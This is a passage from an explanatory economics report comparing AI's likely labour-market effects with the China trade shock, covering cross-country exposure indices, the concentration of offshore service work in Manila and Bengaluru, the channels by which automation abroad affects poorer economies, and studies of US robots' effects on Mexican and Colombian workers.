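Cardiff Garcia, who hosts the podcast, raised the good objection that educated workers may have adapted well in the past because the shocks hit other people. An engineer who left a furniture company in 2003 could move to a bank or a software firm, where Chinese imports were no threat. If AI can do much of the engineer's work, it can also do much of it at the bank. Ozimek replied that educated workers have more fallback options and can accept a slightly worse job. His reply is plausible, and 80 years of lower unemployment among educated workers support it, but in none of those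 years could a technology do their main tasks.

The comparison also describes people who already have jobs, whereas the clearest sign of AI in American payroll data so far is that firms are hiring fewer young workers. The two shocks may be more alike in this respect, since much of the decline in factory employment also came from young people who were never hired.

The worst-hit places are about equally exposed in both shocks, if both ratios describe shares of exposed workers. If 27 percent of workers are exposed to AI in the average area, a ratio of 1.2 puts the top ten at about 32 percent. For the China shock, an average of 5 percent and a ratio of 5.8 put the worst-hit places at a little under 30 percent. But with AI, the rest of the country is almost as exposed as the top ten. This even spread is good news only if AI eliminates a much smaller fraction of exposed jobs than the China shock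 did.

The China shock eliminated 1 to 2 million jobs, roughly a sixth to a third of the 6 million that were highly exposed. If AI eliminated the same share of the jobs exposed to it, 4.5 to 9 percent of all American workers would lose their jobs. There is no evidence that AI exposure leads to job losses at anything like that rate, and halving the time a task takes threatens jobs much less than a rival product at half the price does.

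### What would happen to firms?

The main difference between the shocks, according to Autor, is how they affect employers. Chinese competition pushed prices below what many American manufacturers could match, so they shrank or closed, and some towns lost a whole industry at once. AI lets a firm do the same work with fewer people, which most managers will welcome. In *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, Gardels reports that Autor expects AI to remove functions from many industries while the industries survive. Autor's example is clerical work. The United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but few people noticed because, in his words, "There is no clerical capital of America."

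A firm that profits from AI can retrain staff and keep buying from its suppliers, so a chain of closures like the one that hit the furniture cluster in Hickory is less likely. But a sofa maker in 2003 had as much reason as its workers to want Chinese imports to slow down, while a bank that saves money by replacing its payroll clerks with AI has no such reason to want AI slowed.

### Speed, scale and the government's response

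The Economic Innovation Group says its reassuring view could be wrong in two ways. AI could spread much faster than Chinese imports did, since replacing someone who works on a laptop might only require installing an AI agent. It could also displace most of the 27 percent, or more. The group considers both unlikely because data centers take time to build and are getting more expensive. It also argues that losses on that scale would come with rapid economic growth, which would create demand for other workers. It acknowledges that if AI upended the labor market overnight, comparisons with the China shock would be pointless.

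The exposure scores are based on 2023 ratings by people and GPT-4 of what AI could do, and Ozimek calls them "definitely guesswork". The AI agents of late 2026 can carry out long pieces of computer work that no model could manage then. For this reason, *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of regional labor markets, warns that estimated effects may change as newer scores appear. Updated scores would probably move more jobs over the cutoff, so the group's estimate of scale is its least reliable number. They would be unlikely to concentrate the exposure in a few American towns, because office work exists everywhere. The finding about education would hold as long as AI mainly does office work, but would weaken if robots began to do manual jobs too.

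Adoption data give more support to the view that the shock will be slow. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that most firms use AI but few use it deeply, and that most of their spending goes on subscriptions. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term, with larger companies planning bigger cuts in routine clerical jobs. But the survey came out in May 2026, and a company that already subscribes can expand its use quickly. The hardware shortage only partly slows this expansion, because newer models can do the same task with less computing.

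Governments would have some tools that were of little use against the China shock. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could do almost nothing for Hickory while the rest of the economy was growing. If jobs disappeared everywhere at once, it could cut rates to raise spending. This would help less than usual if firms met the extra demand with AI instead of new staff. Ozimek would add a wage subsidy for low-paid workers and a safety net that doesn't depend on why someone lost a job. Autor favors universal basic capital, in which the government gives each person a starting investment, so that people who own little besides their skills would gain something if AI made those skills less valuable.

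All of this assumes that the country that loses the jobs also gets the growth. For the Philippines or India, it may not.

### Why do rankings of exposed countries differ?

Most studies of exposure suggest that poorer countries are safer than rich ones, but the studies measure different things and disagree about particular countries. The IMF counts jobs in exposed occupations, then assesses whether AI would be more likely to help those workers or replace them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025) applies the same two steps to Philippine survey data.

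In *Disruption without Dividend?*, an International Labour Organization (ILO) working paper, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) estimate that about 32 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 15 percent in low-income ones are exposed to AI, which is lower than the IMF's estimates. Their scores are based on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. The ILO and a Polish research institute rated these tasks with the help of 1,640 workers, a panel of experts and an AI model.

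Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, use the ILO's scores in another way. They do not count the jobs above a cutoff but average the scores over each country's whole workforce:

*n*ᵢ = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ*e*ⱼ / Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of people in country *i* who work in occupation *j*, and *e*ⱼ is that occupation's score, which is the same in every country. Across 141 countries, the index ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance industry. The white-collar share of the workforce alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation. The index predicts fairly well how much people in a country use AI tools.

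Fixed exposure scores assume that an accountant in Mozambique does the same work as one in Poland. Using skills surveys, Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in poorer countries do far less of the analytical work that AI affects most, even within the same occupation, so fixed scores overstate exposure there. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, which covers 25 countries with 3.5 billion people, adds that many workers in low-income countries lack the electricity or internet access to use AI at all.

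Poor internet access does not protect all workers equally. Gmyrek and colleagues found that people in jobs AI could automate, such as clerks, are usually online even in low-income countries, while many workers whom AI could help are not. Poor countries could therefore lose clerical jobs, which make up a large part of their good jobs, before they see much benefit from AI.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) replaces fixed scores with a language model's judgments of whether automating each of 18,797 tasks would be feasible under local conditions in each of 124 countries. In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of the judgments changed from exposed to not exposed when the model considered the country itself instead of the United States, compared with only 6.7 percent in high-income countries. A language model's judgments about countries like South Sudan deserve some suspicion,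 but the country-specific scores predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed scores did in 11 of 12 countries.

In the atlas, the share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. China probably ranks so high because Garg and colleagues include every kind of automation, from factory robots to simple rule-based software. Murugan and colleagues leave China out of their ranking because they lack detailed occupation data for it. In low-income countries, AI is central to only about 35 percent of the exposed tasks in the atlas, compared with more than 70 percent in the richest countries. A reader who treats the atlas as a ranking of AI exposure will therefore overestimate the risk to poorer countries.

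These national figures do not depend on who pays for the work. India's average is low because only 14 percent of its workers have office jobs, compared with 61 percent in the United States. An Indian programmer whose client is a bank in New York counts the same as one whose client is a bank in Mumbai. A national average also cannot show that many such programmers work in the same two cities.

### Is offshore service work concentrated in a few places?

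India's official data suggest that information and communication jobs are strongly concentrated in certain states. *India's Services Sector* (2025), by the government policy think tank NITI Aayog, reports the share of each state's workers who are in services and the share of those service workers who are in information and communication. In Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, these were 32.9 and 12.7 percent in 2023–24, so about 4.2 percent of all workers in the state were in information and communication. The share in Telangana, whose capital is Hyderabad, was also about 4.2 percent. Both states have about 3.1 times the national share of 1.3 percent, while Bihar has less than a third of it.

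A state is much larger than an American commuting zone, and both of these states include a great deal of farmland. Most of the jobs are probably in Bengaluru and Hyderabad, and if so, the share in those cities must be well above 4 percent. Chandigarh, a city that the statistics treat as a separate territory, reaches 9.3 percent, about seven times the national share. Delhi has only 2.3 times the national share, so not all big cities specialize in this work.

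The category is an imperfect measure of offshore work because it includes telecoms, publishing and broadcasting for Indian customers and leaves out call centers, which India's statisticians class as business support. Exports are a better measure, and they are more concentrated. Karnataka has about 5 percent of India's population but nearly 43 percent of the country's IT exports, according to the state budget as reported by The South First, an Indian news site. IBEF, a government-backed body that promotes Indian business, puts the state's services exports at $159 billion in the year to March 2025, more than any other state's.

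The offshore industry in the Philippines is even more concentrated in one city. BusinessWorld's *Philippine IT-BPM industry expected to outpace global growth* cites an industry representative who puts 32 percent of the jobs outside Metro Manila, which leaves about two-thirds inside it. The region has roughly an eighth of the country's population, so its share of the jobs is more than five times its share of the population. The ratio for the ten American areas most exposed to Chinese imports is similar, at 5.8, although it is relative to exposed workers rather than population.

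Cebu, the second center, had over 160,000 of the industry's 1.82 million jobs at the end of 2024, according to SunStar's *Cebu solidifies lead in IT-BPM boom*. The article also gives Cebu's share as 15 percent, but its job counts imply about 9 percent. Only a quarter of the industry's jobs were outside Metro Manila before the pandemic, and the industry expects that share to reach 40 percent by 2028.

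So a shock spread thinly over the importing country can be concentrated in the exporting one. When thousands of American companies each cancel a small support contract, no American town loses much, but many of the canceled contracts were served from the same few districts of Manila. Metro Manila is still less dependent on this industry than Hickory was on factories. The industry has about 1.2 million jobs there among some 14 million residents, whereas 43 percent of Hickory's working-age adults had factory jobs.

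Autor's distinction between functions and industries also doesn't hold in Manila. Customer support is one department of an American retailer, but offshoring made it an industry in the Philippines. *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), from the industry association IBPAP, counts 1.68 million of the industry's 1.89 million jobs in contact centers and business processes, with 65 to 70 percent of buyers in North America. An AI agent that clients can buy directly is a cheaper rival to a contractor in Manila, much as a Chinese sofa was to a factory in Hickory. The contractor has an option the sofa maker lacked, because it can use the same AI to sell a cheaper service with fewer staff. That might save the company, but many of its workers would still lose their jobs.

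Bengaluru may be more like Raleigh than Hickory. It has many educated workers and a wide range of technology firms, traits the Economic Innovation Group would expect in a place that recovers. But a programmer in Raleigh could move to another American city with plenty of similar jobs, while in India such jobs are scarce outside a few states. The people who sell meals and rides to programmers have even less to fall back on. NITI Aayog estimates that about 87 percent of India's service workers have no social security.

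## How can automation in one country reduce work in another?

Automation reduces work abroad most directly when a client uses an AI agent for tasks it used to pay foreign workers to do. It can also reduce work abroad in five other ways. Automated producers can undercut foreign exporters, local firms can buy foreign AI agents instead of hiring, displaced workers may buy fewer imports, migrants can lose work and send less money home, and a country that exports less can face a weaker currency and higher interest rates. Each route also has an offsetting effect, such as cheaper imports.

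### Clients automate work they had sent abroad

The US retailer with a contractor in Manila could keep its contract at first but ask for a lower price at the next renewal and move the simplest tickets to an AI agent, while the contractor stops replacing staff who leave. The job losses would then take one or two contract terms to appear, which is still fast because the retailer has no factory to build. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that automation could close off service exports even sooner than manufacturing, since running one more agent costs almost nothing.

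The main offset is that clients may order more support once it is cheaper. As an illustration, take a Manila contractor whose 1,000 staff answer a million tickets a year at $10 each. AI halves the labor per ticket, and the price falls by 40 percent, to $6. The number of staff the contractor then needs depends on the demand elasticity *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If *e* is the same at every price, employment as a fraction of its old level becomes

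0.5 × 0.6^(−*e*)

The 0.5 is the labor per ticket relative to before, and 0.6^(−*e*) is the factor by which the number of tickets grows. At *e* = 1, clients order 1.67 million tickets and the contractor needs 833 staff, 17 percent fewer than before. Employment is unchanged near *e* = 1.36, where the number of tickets doubles. At *e* = 2, clients order 2.78 million tickets and the contractor needs 1,389 staff, 39 percent more than before.

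A price cut of 40 percent is generous, because halving the labor saves that much only if wages make up 80 percent of the cost and the AI is free. If the contractor or the AI supplier keeps half of that saving, the price falls by only 20 percent, and employment stays level only if the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is about 3.1.

| Demand elasticity | Change in jobs if the price falls by 40 percent | Change in jobs if the price falls by 20 percent |
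|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −35 percent | −44 percent |
| 1 | −17 percent | −38 percent |
| 2 | +39 percent | −22 percent |

Customer support probably has a low elasticity, because people contact a retailer when something has gone wrong, and cheaper support does not cause more problems. Software may have a higher elasticity, since most companies would commission more programs if programmers cost less. The formula also assumes that a person in Manila still works on every ticket. If the client buys an AI agent that handles tickets alone, the labor per ticket is zero, so growth in demand does not bring the jobs back.

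A more capable AI is not necessarily worse for poorer countries that do routine office work for rich ones. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* summarizes research by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamas, who start from a world where rich countries solve the hard problems and poorer ones do the routine work. If AI can do only routine work, poorer countries can use it for that and move their most knowledgeable workers into problem solving, which they could perhaps even export. If AI can solve hard problems, rich countries gain problem solvers, who need more routine work done for them, so demand for workers in poorer countries rises. This last result probably requires computing power to be scarce, because an AI that can solve hard problems can usually do routine work too.

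### When does a client's saving create new work?

A retailer that saves money on support can cut its prices, sell more and hire more people for the tasks that it has not automated. Economists call this the productivity effect, after a theory of offshoring that Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, built to explain wages in rich countries. They ask what happens to low-skilled workers when it becomes cheaper to send low-skilled tasks abroad, and they split the change in those workers' wage into three parts:

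*ŵ* = −Ω̂ + μ₁*p̂* − μ₂ d*I* / (1 − *I*)

A hat means a percentage change, and *w* is the wage of low-skilled workers in the country that offshores. Ω is the average cost of getting low-skilled tasks done, compared with doing them all at home. When offshoring gets cheaper, Ω falls, so the first term, the productivity effect, is positive. The second term covers the price *p* of goods that need a lot of low-skilled labor. This price often falls, which lowers the wage. In the third term, *I* is the share of tasks firms do abroad. As it rises, workers lose their old tasks and have to find others, which can also lower the wage. The two μs measure how strongly the wage responds.

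The productivity effect is larger when firms have already moved more work abroad. If a company does 10 of its 100 support tasks abroad and the cost of doing them there falls by a fifth, it saves a fifth of the cost of those 10 tasks. If it does 60 abroad, it saves six times as much. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg conclude that the effect is small when firms offshore few tasks, but can outweigh the need to reabsorb displaced workers when they already offshore many. *Offshoring Tasks, yet Creating Jobs?* (Kohler and Wrona, 2010) finds something similar in a model with unemployment, where cheaper offshoring both destroys and creates jobs and total employment may not rise or fall steadily. *Revisiting the Employment Impact of Offshoring* (Wright, 2013) also weighs the direct loss of jobs against the extra output that the savings make possible.

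An AI agent is in some ways another place to send tasks, so part of this reasoning carries over. Firms that already use agents heavily would gain the most from cheaper ones and have the most reason to expand. But all three papers are about workers in the offshoring firms' home country. If the retailer grows, it will hire warehouse staff in Ohio. Support staff in Manila benefit only if the retailer still needs some tasks done there.

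### Automated producers undercut foreign exporters

A producer that automates can also take customers from exporters in countries where nobody has adopted AI. AI Frontiers uses wages to explain the risk. A garment worker who earns $3 a day competes with an American who would earn $150, and this fifty-to-one gap makes up for shipping costs and the exporter's other disadvantages.

Automation can remove most of a low-wage exporter's cost advantage even if the ratio of wages stays the same. Suppose a shirt takes half an hour of work, which costs about $9.40 in the United States and 19 cents in the exporting country, a difference of about $9.20. If machines cut the work to three minutes, the labor costs about 94 cents in the United States and 2 cents in the exporting country. The difference shrinks to 92 cents, which may not cover shipping and tariffs. The exporter can buy the same machines, but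 it often pays more interest on the loan.

Automation in one country displaces factory work in another more slowly than it displaces service contracts, because companies have to finance and install the machines. AI Frontiers reports a forecast that Bangladesh could lose as much as 60 percent of its garment jobs in 15 years, but notes that it is too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing. Most of what economists know about this effect on factory work comes from industrial robots. Automation may also keep countries from gaining new jobs. Kenya, for example, hopes to bring in a million outsourcing jobs over five years and may not get them.

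Two effects offset the job losses abroad. Shirts become cheaper for everyone who buys them, including people in poor countries. Automated factories that sell more also buy more cloth, buttons and parts, and some of their suppliers are abroad.

### Local firms buy foreign AI agents

When a firm replaces its own staff with AI, the job losses come from a common shock, but the firm's payments for the AI go abroad if the supplier is foreign. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) gives the example of an accounting firm that uses a foreign AI agent to serve more local clients per hour of paid work.

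Suppose a firm in São Paulo replaces a clerk who earned $12,000 a year with an AI agent that costs $4,000 a year from a foreign supplier. The firm and its clients keep $8,000, and $4,000 leaves Brazil. Brazil's national income rises if the clerk finds other work that pays more than $4,000 a year. If the supplier has no serious competitors and charges $11,000, the clerk has to earn more than $11,000 elsewhere for Brazil to gain. Whether national income rises or falls therefore depends on the supplier's price and on what the clerk earns next.

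Brazil also has to earn the dollars it sends to the agents' supplier. An exporter that uses agents may sell more abroad and bring in those dollars itself, while an accounting firm with only local clients cannot. This is why agents in local services are the greater risk in Levy Yeyati's model. But agents also make accounting cheaper, so residents may be able to buy more even if the country's income falls, provided that the supplier doesn't keep most of the saving.

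Displaced clerks in poorer countries often cannot afford to stay unemployed, so this route may lead to worse jobs rather than fewer jobs. In Bolivia, Peru and Honduras, more than two-thirds of workers are informal, working without legal protection or social insurance. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy that imports AI. In the model, cheaper AI weakens formal employment and moves more workers into informal jobs if AI mainly replaces formal workers, but expands formal employment if AI mainly makes those workers more productive.

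Firms could adopt AI quickly, since they need little more than a subscription and a good internet connection. Adoption will take longer where firms lack reliable power or where the price in dollars is high compared with local wages.

### Displaced workers buy fewer imports

An American office worker who loses a job may put off buying a phone or jacket made abroad, so foreign factories sell less. If a million such workers each cut their spending by $40,000 a year, and a tenth of that would have gone on imports, foreign producers would lose $4 billion in sales a year. That loss would be spread over every country that sells to the United States, so it would probably hurt any one of them less than losing its outsourcing contracts.

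The best-known story of this kind is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that Citrini Research, a financial research firm, and Alap Shah published in February 2026. Written as a memo from June 2028, it describes companies that lay off office workers, spend the savings on more AI and then lay off more, while the unemployed spend less. In the story, US unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 index of American shares falls by 38 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

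Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that the money companies save on wages stays in the economy because they pass it on in lower prices, which raise people's purchasing power, or invest it, distribute it or pay it in taxes. Citadel argues that total spending would collapse only if labor income collapsed and the owners of capital spent nothing. It adds that if companies automated office work very quickly, demand for computing would push up its price until some workers were cheaper than AI again.

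Citadel's first argument is strong for the United States as a whole but weaker for a particular exporter, since the people who receive the savings may not buy what the displaced workers bought. Some of the money goes into data centers, and Georgieva notes that AI investment is lifting growth in the Asian countries that supply the hardware. A chip plant in Taiwan could therefore gain orders while a garment factory in Bangladesh loses them.

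Layoffs would noticeably affect trade only once they were large enough to reduce spending across a whole economy. Total employment shows no sign of layoffs on that scale so far, and central banks could respond to them by cutting interest rates.

### Migrants lose work and send less money home

Remittances, the money that migrants send to their families, can carry a shock to countries that export very little. Tajikistan received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2024, equal to 47.9 percent of its GDP, and most of it came from Russia. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, remittances equal about 25 percent of GDP, and more than 80 percent of them come from the United States.

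Murugan and colleagues adjust their index of national AI exposure to account for remittances. Before the adjustment, Tajikistan scores only 0.222, compared with 0.298 for Russia and 0.333 for Germany, another source of remittances. The adjustment raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300, about the 75th percentile of the sample. Exposure also rises in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10 percent of GDP. However, Tajikistan's adjusted score is higher than Russia's own, even though Tajikistan earns much of its income at home. Weighting home output and remittances by their size would give only about 0.25.

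A bigger problem is that the adjustment uses the exposure of the average worker in the host country. Russia's score is high because of its office jobs, while many Tajik migrants work on building sites, which today's AI barely affects. These migrants would lose work mainly if displaced Russian office workers had fewer homes built or began competing for manual jobs. The measure works better for Indians who write software in the United States, since they do work that AI agents do and send part of their pay home.

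Remittances can fall within weeks of a layoff, and families notice immediately because they often spend the money on food and rent. Migrants may partly protect their families by cutting their own spending first. If the home country's currency weakens, each dollar they send also buys more there, at least until prices catch up.

### Weaker exports lower the currency and raise borrowing costs

An Indian contractor with American clients earns dollars but pays most of its staff in rupees, so it exchanges dollars for rupees. When such firms export less, they buy fewer rupees, and the rupee loses value. Oil and other imports then cost more, and Indian companies that borrowed in dollars need more rupees to repay their loans. Foreign lenders may respond by charging higher interest. Montes-Rojas and colleagues model this as a risk premium that depends on the country's foreign debt. Higher interest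 rates discourage investment across the economy, so a bricklayer who never worked for a foreign client can also lose work.

India is a good test because, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026), its growth has relied on services, whereas China, Japan and Korea grew by exporting manufactured goods. Software services exports have grown from 3.3 percent of India's GDP before the pandemic to 5.2 percent, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). The Indian rating agency ICRA reports that India imported $93.6 billion more goods than it exported in the last three months of 2025. A services surplus of $57.5 billion and $35.2 billion of mostly private transfers, including remittances, covered nearly all of the gap. After payments to foreign investors and lenders, India had a current account deficit (payments abroad minus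 income from abroad) of $13.2 billion.

Citrini's essay includes a version of this route, which Padmanabhan (2026) summarizes in *TCS, Infosys, Wipro at risk as AI threatens India's IT export engine*. In this scenario, the cost of an AI coding agent falls to roughly the price of electricity, and clients cancel contracts with India's largest IT companies. India loses much of an export industry worth more than $200 billion a year, and the rupee falls 18 percent against the dollar in four months. By the first quarter of 2028, the IMF, which lends to countries short of foreign currency, has begun "preliminary discussions" with the Indian government.

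None of this has happened. Citrini's preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction". According to Mudgill (2026), in *Contract cancellations at TCS, Infosys, Wipro*, the essay also describes IT services as the largest contributor to India's current account surplus. India in fact has a deficit, which these exports keep small.

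Each step in the scenario is possible, but reaching the last one would take a very large loss of exports. India's software services exports rose by 8.2 percent to $221.4 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026). Losing a quarter of them would cost about $55 billion a year and roughly double the current account deficit. The IMF (2025) projected a deficit of 1.4 percent of GDP for the year to March 2027, and the loss would add about 1.3 percentage points. India's foreign exchange reserves peaked at $728.5 billion, which could in principle cover the loss for more than a decade.

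If enough investors expect a country's exports to fall, its currency can fall long before the exports do. According to Khaleej Times' *India explores steps to mobilise dollar inflows as rupee slides, sources say* (2026), investors pulled $19 billion out of Indian shares in March and April 2026.

The rupee fell in 2026, but mostly because the Iran war pushed up the price of the oil that India imports. It had lost 5.5 percent by early May and reached a low of 96.84 per dollar later that month. The India Forum's *India's economic problems aren't about currency or gold, it's about AI* (2026) argues that currency markets were already pricing in the threat from AI. That may explain some of the fall, but service exports were still growing, and by 17 November the rupee had recovered to 93.57, according to EconoTimes' *Currency Moves May Weigh on Indian IT Margins, HSBC Analysts Say* (2026). In November,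 Axis Bank expected limited pressure on the rupee, partly because of strong services earnings and easing oil prices, according to Business Today's *India's $40 billion trade deficit raises concerns* (2026).

A weaker currency also helps exporters, which is the main offset. In July 2026 the rating agency Crisil expected a rupee 5 to 7 percent weaker to support Indian IT companies' revenue that year, but not the next (IANS, 2026, *India's IT Sector Growth Stays Muted Over AI Disruptions and Weak Spending*). A weaker currency helps much more against human competitors than against AI. Suppose an Indian contractor charges $4 million for support, has all its costs in rupees and passes on all of an 18 percent fall in the currency. Its price drops to about $3.3 million, which could win a contract from a rival in Manila but is still more than three times the AI agent's $1 million cost. The weaker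 rupee would also make foreign AI agents more expensive for Indian firms, which could slow automation at home.

### Why a fall in AI share prices is a different shock

AI could also damage foreign economies through financial markets without replacing any workers. Georgieva warns that disappointing earnings at AI companies could cause share prices to fall, and that investors around the world hold these shares. The companies also borrow heavily and invest in one another, so losses at one could spread to the rest. Over two years, the largest cloud companies went from issuing under 1 percent of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, to issuing 10 percent.

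IntelliNews' *India's depreciating currency a symptom of structural problems for New Delhi* attributes a small part of the rupee's fall to foreign investors, who sold Indian shares partly because India has few listed AI and chip companies. The selling weakened the rupee without clients having to cancel any contracts. If AI shares fell, some of that money might return to India, but investors who panic often sell shares in poorer countries too.

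Citrini's scenario combines the two shocks, with American shares falling because AI has displaced so many workers. Georgieva's warning also covers the opposite case, in which AI earns less than investors expected. If AI earned less because it did less work than companies had hoped, pension funds in Europe and Asia would lose money, but call centers in Manila would probably keep more of their clients.

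## What did robots in rich countries do to jobs in poorer ones?

Robots in American factories slowed Mexican exports to the United States and probably led to some job losses in Mexico. The best estimate of those losses is modest, and one careful study finds no overall loss. Colombian workers in similar positions earned slightly less. In other rich countries, firms that installed robots often later bought more from poorer countries.

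Industrial robots are the closest measured case of automation in one country affecting jobs in another. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, has collected sales data from nearly all robot makers since 1993, by country and industry. Many poorer countries had almost no robots of their own, so any effect of robots on jobs there had to come from abroad.

### How do economists measure exposure to foreign robots?

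Mexico sends about 80 percent of its exports to the United States. Since 1965 its maquiladoras, factories that produce only for export, have been able to import parts tariff-free, assemble them and ship the finished goods back. By 2002 maquiladoras employed 28 percent of the country's manufacturing workers. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, asked whether robots in the United States had taken over some of this assembly between 1990 and 2015.

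Faber adapts the shift-share measure that economists used for Chinese imports. The shift is now the growth in US robots in each industry, and the share is the part of a local labor market's workforce in that industry's export plants:

*F*ᵢ = Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ × Δ*R*ⱼ × *O*ⱼ / *L*ⱼ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the share of workers in area *i* who worked in export plants of industry *j* in 1990. Δ*R*ⱼ is the number of robots industry *j* added in the United States, and *O*ⱼ is the value of its imports from Mexico relative to US output. *L*ⱼ is the number of workers in the industry's export plants across Mexico. Multiplying by *O*ⱼ leaves out robots in industries that buy nothing from Mexico.

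Suppose American electronics factories add 20,000 robots, and electronics imports from Mexico equal 5 percent of US electronics output. The formula then counts 1,000 of the robots as competing with Mexican workers. If Mexico had 100,000 workers in electronics export plants, that is 10 robots per thousand workers. A town with a tenth of its workforce in such plants has an exposure of 1 robot per thousand workers. By Faber's preferred estimate, the share of its working-age adults with jobs would grow by 0.58 percentage points less over a decade. In a town with 20,000 working-age adults, that is 116 jobs.

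This comparison could get cause and effect backwards, because American carmakers might have bought robots in response to worker shortages in Mexican car towns. Faber uses robots in nine European countries as an instrument for US robots, since Europe buys little from Mexico and its factories had no reason to respond to Mexican labor shortages. A second instrument replaces each industry's imports from Mexico with its use of imported parts from all countries. The method would still fail if another shock hit the same industries at the same time. Faber adjusts for three likely ones (Chinese competition, the 1994 North American trade agreement and computers), and the result holds when any single industry is left out. Areas that later became exposed had also followed a similar path to other areas between 1970 and 1990.

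### Which Mexican workers lost?

Only 251 of Mexico's 1,805 local labor markets had any exposure. Exposure averaged 0.30 robots per thousand workers nationwide, which lowered growth in the employment rate by 0.43 percentage points over the 25 years. Mexico had about 62 million working-age people on average in that period, so this comes to roughly 270,000 jobs. The whole effect came after 2000, when robots became better and more common.

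Men lost more jobs than women, and people who had only finished primary school lost the most. Nearly all the losses were among machine operators, who had about 470,000 fewer jobs by Faber's calculation. Job gains in craft work, shops and other services made up for some of these losses.

The United States installed 234,000 robots between 1993 and 2015, which works out to slightly more than one Mexican job lost per robot. The loss in the United States seems to have been larger. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), whose method Faber extends, found that robots lowered employment and wages in exposed American areas. Faber cites its estimate of about six local jobs lost per robot.

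The national total is less certain than the finding that exposed areas did worse. Like the totals for the China shock, it rests on the assumption that areas without exposure neither gained nor lost. It also depends heavily on how the robots are allocated to towns. An earlier draft, *Robots and reshoring* (Faber 2019), put the loss at about 2 million jobs, more than seven times the later estimate. That draft allocated American robots according to where all of an industry's workers were, whereas the later version uses only workers in export plants, the ones competing with the robots.

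Exports are a weaker check on the mechanism than they first appear. Average exposure cut growth in exports per worker by about $1,600 between 2004 and 2014, when growth averaged about $8,200. Faber treats this as a 20 percent cut in output and infers a loss of about 400,000 of the 2 million jobs in export plants, which is close to the other estimates. But the 20 percent is a cut in growth, so the cut in output must be smaller. When Faber compares only the 251 areas that had maquiladoras in 1990, the effect on the value of exports halves and is no longer distinguishable from zero, though the falls in jobs and in the number of exporting plants remain.

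Exposed areas also had other troubles: Boix, González-Rostani and Owen (2025) link foreign robots to more violence by organized crime in Mexico.

### Why does another study of Mexico find no overall loss of jobs?

*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) uses Mexican tax records of each municipality's exports by destination. One more US robot per thousand workers lowered growth in an area's exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. Between 2004 and 2014, the number of US robots per thousand workers rose by about half a robot, which slowed that growth by about 3.3 percent, while exports per worker grew by about 110 percent in the average area. Overall wage employment did not change.

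Manufacturing employment did change, falling in some areas and rising in others. One more US robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people employed in manufacturing by about 0.11 percentage points in areas where robots could do an average share of the jobs, and by 0.31 points where they could do twice that share. Areas with few replaceable jobs gained manufacturing work. One possible reason is that exposed areas imported more American raw materials and parts, which robots may have made cheaper.

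Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler probably disagree with Faber mainly because they measure exposure differently. They weight US robots by each industry's share of an area's exports to the United States, regardless of how much the area exports. If two towns export only electronics, but one has 10 percent of its workers in export plants and the other has 1 percent, the first town is ten times as exposed by Faber's measure, while the two are equally exposed by theirs. Their measure suits a study of exports, since both towns' exports face the same competition. It is less suited to finding job losses, because the second town has few export jobs to lose.

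The difference in period matters less than the dates suggest. Faber's data begin in 1990, but the losses appear only after 2000, and the other study also measures jobs from 2000 to 2015. That study's export weights, however, date from 2004, after Mexico had lost many export plants in the US recession of 2001. Towns that lost plants early could therefore count as less exposed than they had been.

People may also have moved. Faber finds that the working-age population grew more slowly in exposed areas, which would hide part of the job loss in the share of people with work. Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler find no effect on net migration. Their calculations suggest they would need about 1,000 more local labor markets to detect an effect as small as the one they found for Mexico's own robots, so their result for total employment is only weak evidence against a loss as small as Faber's.

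Ripani, Soler and colleagues (2020), in *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean*, found that US robots lowered employment and wages in Colombia and Brazil but raised employment in Mexico. The two detailed studies of Mexico both found that exports grew more slowly and that factory workers in jobs that robots could do lost out. Whether Mexico as a whole lost jobs is less clear.

### Colombian workers lost pay more than jobs

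In Mexico, economists have to separate the effects of American robots from those of Mexico's own. This is barely a problem in Colombia, which had only 124 robots in 2016. Colombia's social security records also let economists track individual workers from job to job.

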